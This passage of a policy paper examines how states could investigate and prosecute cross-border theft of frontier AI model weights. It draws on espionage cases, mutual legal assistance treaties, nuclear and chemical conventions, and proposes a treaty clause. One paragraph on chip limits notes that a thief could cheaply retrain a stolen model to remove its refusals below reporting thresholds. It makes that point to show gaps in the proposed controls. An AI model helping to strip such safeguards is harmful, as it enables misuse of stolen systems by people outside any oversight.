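The United States took a different approach in May 2014, when it published charges against five officers of Unit 61398 of China's army. It accused them of hacking a trade union and five companies, including US Steel and the nuclear supplier Westinghouse. The 31 counts included economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Prosecutors alleged that the officers took pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building power plants with a Chinese state-owned company.

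China called the charges fabricated and suspended a cyber working group that the two governments had set up the year before. None of the five is publicly known to have faced a court, so no judge or jury has tested the evidence against them.

The indictment failed to bring about a trial, but it let the United States accuse named officers in detail without China's permission, and it made travel risky for them. Kurosaki points out that indictments and sanctions penalize those responsible only after the asset has been stolen. These measures also rest on each country's domestic law, so allies that act together have still not jointly found a breach of international law.

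Indictments work better when a state agency relies on outsiders. In 2017 the United States charged two Russian intelligence officers and two hackers over the theft of data from Yahoo. It could not take the officers into custody, but one of the hackers, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada. He stopped contesting extradition, pleaded guilty and received a five-year sentence.

### D's side of the argument

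The accusation may be wrong. In February 2018 malware disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and some of its code pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers then found that some of this evidence was forged, and the United States later charged Russian military officers with the attack. A rival of D that stole a model could plant similar clues to implicate D.

Prosecutors can also misread technical evidence. In 2015 the United States charged Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University, with fraud for allegedly sharing a protected design with colleagues in China. It dropped the case four months later, after other scientists explained that his diagrams showed a different device. A prosecutor could similarly mistake a resemblance between two models for evidence that weights were stolen.

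D may have no way to check A's allegation. If A learned about the agency's role from an intercepted message, A may withhold the message and ask D to trust a summary. D would then have to open its most sensitive files on the word of a rival, whose request might be an attempt to gather intelligence. An allegation can also be much weaker than a headline suggests. The US advisory of September 2026 on distillation alleges only that the government may have known about the companies' activities, not that Beijing ordered them, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026).

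The country investigating the theft may also spy. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had broken into the Chinese company Huawei and obtained some of its source code. The United States says it does not steal secrets to help its own companies, but Huawei's code was still taken. In another case, hackers took the background records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. US officials suspected China, which denied it. Kurosaki recounts that a former director of the CIA and the NSA called the theft "honorable espionage work".

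The United States has also refused to surrender its own officers. CIA agents abducted an Egyptian cleric known as Abu Omar in Milan in 2003. The State Department's legal adviser said in 2007 that the United States would not extradite the agents if Italy asked, and an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence in 2009. If A has a similar record, it can hardly treat D's refusal as an admission of guilt.

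These arguments justify asking for evidence, setting conditions and keeping unrelated secrets out of the file, but not letting the company's logs disappear. If D believed the accusation was false, it could still preserve the logs under seal while the two states argued.

### What A can still do

A's investigators can look for traces the agency has left in other countries. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague with equipment for breaking into the wireless network of the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog. One carried a receipt for a taxi ride to the airport from a street beside a military intelligence building in Moscow. The equipment held traces of its use in other countries. The Dutch expelled the men, who held diplomatic passports, and shared what they had found. In October the United States charged the four men and three of their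 colleagues.

If the engineer met an officer from D in a hotel in B, A can ask B for the hotel's guest register and for phone and payment records. Italian police reconstructed the Abu Omar abduction largely from mobile phone records and hotel bills, without US help. A's intelligence agency can suggest where to look, but prosecutors then face the disclosure problems already described.

A must also choose between publishing its charges and keeping them sealed in the hope that a suspect travels, which may not happen for years. Publishing warns everyone named in the indictment, but it also shows other laboratories how the theft worked and gives allies something specific to act on. A could publish the method and the company's name while keeping the charges sealed against suspects who are likely to travel.

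Sanctions like those on Linwei Ding's company can make it harder for the company in D to buy chips or sell its model abroad, but they also give D another reason to reject A's next request.

### The 2015 understanding

The clearest political commitment on state-backed theft came in September 2015, after reports that the United States was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also promised to respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and created a regular ministerial dialogue and a hotline. The agreement was not a treaty and had no inspections or penalties.

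In June 2016 the US security company FireEye reported that successful intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. FireEye thought that China's military reforms, public exposure of its hackers and US pressure had all contributed. Its figures also excluded any intrusions it had missed, so some of the apparent decline could have been due to stealthier hacking.

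In 2017 US prosecutors charged three men from Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with stealing data about a new satellite navigation product from the US company Trimble between December 2015 and March 2016. The Justice Department said it had asked China for help and received no meaningful response. The charges did not accuse the Chinese government, although outside researchers had linked Boyusec to its Ministry of State Security. By November 2018 a senior NSA official was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. China denied this.

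The understanding may have reduced commercial hacking for a time, or it may have encouraged China to move the work to less visible groups. The public evidence is not enough to tell which happened. It is clearer that the promise to assist investigations did not produce reliable help.

The understanding's main distinction, between commercial and other purposes, would also be hard to apply to stolen weights. An agency may want a model for military planning, which the text does not forbid, and later give it to a company, which the text does forbid if the purpose was commercial. A would have to prove what the agency intended, and the best evidence of that would be in D.

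### The 2026 channel for AI incidents

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Nobody is publicly known to have used the channel to raise a model theft. Whether a theft would count as an incident depends on what the two governments agree to discuss through the channel.

Such a channel can carry an urgent warning, which the 2000 agreement's central authorities were not set up to do. If criminals had stolen a dangerous model and moved it to a server in China, both governments would have good reason to stop them, and a call might get results much faster than a formal request. The channel would be much less useful if one side suspected the other's intelligence agency of the theft. In October 2016 the United States used a similar link with Russia to complain about election hacking, and reportedly received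 a noncommittal answer.

A message through the channel would not replace an MLA request, just as a call between police forces does not. A prosecutor who needs the logs should therefore send the formal request the same day.

### D refuses

Suppose A and D have a bilateral treaty like the US–China agreement. A asks D to search the company's data centre, and D replies that the search would harm its security. A asks for a fuller explanation and offers to accept the training records alone, with officials' names removed. D refuses again. A then has to build its case from evidence in other countries:

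| What A wants to prove | Evidence outside D | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer copied the weights | The laboratory's access logs; rental and payment records from B | Enough for a conviction, if the records identify the engineer |
| The weights reached D | Traffic records from B and C | Unproved if C's logs are gone |
| The company's model derives from the laboratory's | Tests of the model's answers | Strong suspicion, but distillation remains possible |
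| The company knew about the theft | Payments abroad; messages held by foreign providers | Uncertain |
| D's agency ordered the theft | Meetings or payments in other countries; a witness; intelligence | Unlikely to meet the criminal standard |

A can therefore still try the engineer for trade-secret theft if it can make an arrest. To hold D itself responsible under international law, A would have to show that D's own officers took the weights, or that the engineer acted on D's instructions or under its direction or control.

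D's refusal does not make up for the missing evidence. A state can refuse in good faith, as the court found France had when it relied on its security interests in the Borrel case. Jurors in A should not count D's refusal against the engineer, who has no control over D's government. A's diplomats can give the refusal more weight when deciding whether to impose sanctions, because they do not have to prove the agency's role beyond reasonable doubt.

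## What should an AI agreement say about investigating theft?

An AI agreement could oblige State D to do some of the things it can now refuse to do, at least when the thief is a criminal or a private company. Published proposals contain little on this. They focus on who may train large models and who may buy chips, and leave stolen weights to the treaties already discussed. Drafters could base a better clause on a convention on stolen nuclear material, with some large changes.

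### What the proposals contain

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs and keep most AI chips in monitored buildings. None of the draft's 15 articles mentions stolen weights, MLA or extradition.

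Some of its procedures would still help A. A state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. It must also open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. But an executive council must approve the inspection unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Inspections also concern "dangerous AI activities", meaning steps that make superintelligence more likely, and running a stolen model may not count as one.

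The chip limits would not stop a thief from using the model. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025 and their combined memory at 1,280 gigabytes, which is enough to hold the one-terabyte model in the example. The thief could also train the model further to remove its refusals without triggering a report. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a trillion-weight model on ten million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1% of the 10²² at which reporting begins.

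One article in the draft could even help a state excuse theft. Under it, states promise not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of checking compliance, which include cyber capabilities. An agency caught copying weights could claim that it was looking for a secret training run. The draft limits these means to what international law allows, but states disagree about whether cyber espionage is lawful. An agreement with such an article should say expressly that these means do not include copying weights.

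*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from If Anyone Builds It, acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law, which may explain the omission of legal assistance. Other proposals have different priorities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which members would restrict chip exports. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to enforce non-proliferation, including security requirements, as a question for further research.

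*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into preventing uncontrolled acquisition of resources, detecting capacity outside the control regime, and preventing escape from it. Weight theft fits the third category. It also lets the thief skip the training run, which many of the proposed controls would try to detect.

According to the newsletter aisafetychina, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described AI talks between the US and China as aimed at halting the spread of powerful models to non-state actors. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the analyst Paul Triolo wants the two countries to define red lines on several subjects, including model theft. The paper considers this more than the next phase of talks can deliver.

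### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Government.nl published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories describe rapid alert systems as essential but make a softer commitment on how to share alerts. They "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

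A hacker's theft of frontier weights would plausibly count as a serious cyber incident, but an insider's copying might not. In either case, a state that received an alert would have no duty to preserve logs or answer a prosecutor's request. Developers also promised mechanisms for shutting down models, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes a stolen copy.

The Dutch government's page lists nine governments, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and nine companies as signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Bessent joined the discussion. The alerts would therefore circulate mostly among states that already have treaties with one another. They could still save time, particularly because Hugging Face signed and a thief might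 post stolen weights on its platform.

### The convention on nuclear material

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, sets out what states must do after a theft. Article 5, in the text published by the US non-profit NTI, requires each party to name a contact point for coordinating the recovery of material after an unauthorised removal. A party must also, as soon as possible, tell other states that appear to be affected, and it must help recover the material "to the maximum feasible extent" and ensure its return.

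Parties must help with recovery when any state asks, including one that has not joined. A similar rule for weights would require C to help A in the example, even though they share no cybercrime treaty.

The convention's offences include embezzlement and fraudulent obtaining, so they cover an employee who diverts material entrusted to them. According to an Indian government order reproduced by Indian Kanoon, these offences are extraditable under all the parties' existing and future extradition treaties. A party that does not extradite a suspect must send the case to its own prosecutors "without exception whatsoever". The parties must also give each other the greatest measure of assistance in criminal proceedings.

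The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally required parties to protect material in international transport. A 2005 amendment extended that duty to domestic use and storage and to nuclear facilities. It also barred parties from refusing extradition or MLA on the ground that an offence is political, but let them refuse requests meant to persecute someone. The amendment did not take effect until May 2016. Irish Statute Book's *Extradition (Convention on the Physical Protection Of Nuclear Material) Order 2019* (2019) brought it into Ireland's extradition arrangements three years later.

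Even this convention lets a party withhold information that would endanger its security, and it does not cover material kept for military use.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A clause on stolen model weights should replace the duty to return stolen material with duties to find copies, block access to them and report where else they went. Returning stolen material makes sense for uranium, because the thief no longer has it once police recover it. When police recover one copy of a model, any other copies still work, and the laboratory doesn't need that copy back because it still has the weights.

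Tracing therefore matters more for weights than for uranium. In 2006 Georgian police caught a Russian smuggler with a small quantity of highly enriched uranium. Georgia complained that Russia gave little help in finding the uranium's source, while Russia said the sample it received was too small. The seizure still took that uranium off the black market. But if police seize a server in C without learning where its files went, the company in D can keep using any copy it received.

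Nuclear material also gives off radiation that border guards can detect, and no company legitimately releases it to the public. Many AI developers do publish their model weights, so whether copying a model is a crime has to depend on what its owner allowed. This makes the offence harder to define than theft of nuclear material.

### Legal assistance under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article VII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to criminalize the activities the convention bans, both on the party's territory and when its nationals commit them abroad. Parties must also give one another "the appropriate form of legal assistance". Scher and colleagues borrow the convention's inspections and complaint procedures, but not this duty to provide legal assistance.

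The rule on nationals would help if D refused to extradite the engineer, because D would already have a law against what its citizen did in A. The duty of assistance is weaker because it has no deadline and each party can argue about which form of help is appropriate. It would do little to preserve logs that a hosting company deletes after 30 days.

### A clause on stolen weights

A clause could combine the useful parts of both conventions with deadlines suited to computer evidence:

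1. Each party makes it a crime, with a maximum sentence of at least four years, to copy a covered model's unpublished weights without permission, or knowingly to acquire or run such a copy. Permission to use weights for work does not include permission to take them elsewhere.
2. A party that receives a preservation request has the data preserved, and identifies the next service provider, within eight hours.
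3. A party that finds a copy makes it inaccessible and destroys it when the proceedings end.
4. No party treats the offence as political.
5. A party that refuses any part of a request gives written reasons within five days and keeps the evidence under seal.
6. If the files have changed, a technical body compares the models and reports only the result.
7. A party uses what it receives only for the case in question, and runs the model only in an agreed test.

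The offence would close the gap in both cybercrime conventions for theft by insiders, and its four-year maximum sentence would also bring it within the UN Convention's rules on serious crimes. However, parties would argue at length about which models to cover. A threshold based on training computation is easy to write, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Parties could put the threshold in an annex and let a technical committee update it. The clause would not cover distillation.

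Neither cybercrime convention sets a preservation deadline in hours. An eight-hour deadline would match the EU's emergency deadline for service providers. In the example, A calls B 12 hours after the upload began. B would then identify the company in C by hour 20, and C would preserve the company's logs by hour 28, almost 29 days before they are due to be deleted. The deadline would not stop the model from spreading, because at 2.2 hours per transfer a thief could finish three more copies in each eight-hour period. States would also have to pay for staff at all hours, and small hosting companies would have to respond to them.

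The duty to lock copies would go beyond existing powers to seize data, and would cover the insider thefts that the UN Convention's confiscation rules omit. The main danger is that a mistake could shut down an innocent company's product. If a file's hash matches that of the laboratory's file, the state could lock it at once and have a judge review the decision within days. If the hashes differ, the state should wait for a comparison of the two models. The requesting state should pay compensation if the accusation is wrong.

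Ruling out the political offence exception would remove a ground for refusal that the Budapest Convention allows. It could also weaken a court's ability to protect a genuine dissident, so the clause should keep the nuclear amendment's exception for persecution. D could still refuse by citing its essential interests, a ground few governments would agree to give up.

Both cybercrime conventions require states to give reasons for a refusal, but set no deadline. In the Borrel case, Djibouti waited more than two years to learn why France had refused. The five-day limit comes from the draft by Scher and colleagues, who shortened the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days. Officials facing a short deadline may be more likely to refuse whenever they are unsure, and even a brief reason can reveal something sensitive. Sealing the logs would be much less of a burden on D and would let a later government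 release them.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) offers a precedent for the technical body. After the former Russian officer Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, the OPCW had independent laboratories test samples. It confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent but did not say who had made the agent. A body that compared AI models could likewise find that two models share an origin without knowing who copied the files. It would be the neutral expert that the cybercrime conventions lack.

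Such a body would be an obvious target for spies, as the OPCW was in 2018, so it should test models at the developer's site and keep no copies. Staffing it could also be difficult. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither the United States nor China has an institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models.

The limits on use would apply automatically, whereas under the existing conventions they often depend on conditions the sender attaches. Investigators who found signs of another theft would need permission to use the same evidence to pursue it. The clause would also need an exception for disclosure to the defence. A would have trouble discovering a breach.

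### Three ways to adopt it

The clause could be part of a new AI treaty. D might join a treaty that the United States and China both wanted, but theft might then become a bargaining point in harder disputes about training limits. Negotiation alone could take years. The Council of Europe's AI convention took roughly two years to negotiate and opened for signature in September 2024, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). That convention also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security.

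A protocol to a cybercrime convention could use contact points, definitions and procedures that already exist. It would bind only the states that joined it, and getting them to join could take years. The Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol is still short of its fifth ratification after five years. In the UN talks, states would also have to negotiate the theft clause alongside proposals on extremism and false information.

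A pact among allies would be quickest, particularly if its members used powers their police already had.

| | New AI treaty | Protocol | Pact among allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible members | Rivals as well as allies | Parties to the existing convention | States that already trust one another |
| Likely speed | Years | Years | Perhaps months for preservation; longer for a new offence |
| Easiest parts to include | Technical body, limits on use | Offence, preservation, reasons for refusal | Preservation, locking of copies |
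| Main weakness | Theft depends on agreement about everything else | Disputes over unrelated offences | D stays outside |

Allies should probably begin with a pact and let other states join later. The pact would not bind D, but a thief who wants a reliable server with a fast connection may well rent one in a member state. If B and C had both joined, A could have learned from their logs that the weights went to D. The pact's wording could later serve as the draft for a protocol. Waiting for a comprehensive AI treaty would leave today's gaps open in the hope of including a state that might refuse to join anyway.

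### Spies, false requests and open models

Governments are unlikely to sign a clause that they expect to bind their own spies, but they have accepted similar rules before. The United States and the United Kingdom are parties to the Budapest Convention and made illegal access a crime, while their agencies went on breaking into foreign networks. A clause on stolen weights would be most useful when no government is behind the theft. If D's own agency is the thief, A might get only a written refusal and a promise that the logs are under seal. When the thieves are criminals, even rival governments share an interest. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* describes US officials using export controls to decide who may use leading models, and China moving to keep its most capable models closed. Neither government gains if criminals get hold of such a model.

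D may also suspect that A has invented a theft as an excuse to inspect a competitor's model. The technical body could require A to deposit its hashes, proposed test and threshold before anyone examined the suspect model. A would have to submit its own model to the same examiners and would receive only the score. The parties could also limit the number of requests, as Scher and colleagues limit inspections to 20 a year in each state. But the record of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that states may use such a power too little. No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection of a suspected site since the convention took effect in 1997.

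The risk to people who work with open models is more serious. If the offence had existed when LLaMA leaked, everyone who knowingly downloaded the files could have been guilty of it. The clause should exempt people who obtain weights that are already publicly available, but not the person who leaked them. A company could exploit the exemption by having someone post a stolen model anonymously and then downloading it, and prosecutors would have to prove the arrangement. That loophole seems worth accepting, because arresting downloaders would not bring a public model back under control.

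An offence limited to weights would not cover the test results and messages that journalists and whistleblowers usually rely on. An employee who believes only the model itself can prove a danger should be able to give a regulator access to it through a secure channel. The Paris Call's signatories have promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and Scher and colleagues would add asylum and cancel secrecy agreements that prevent reports of violations. A security researcher who finds weights on an open server also needs an exemption, provided they report the problem promptly and keep no copy. Neither exemption would cover an engineer who sends a terabyte of weights to a server rented under a false name.
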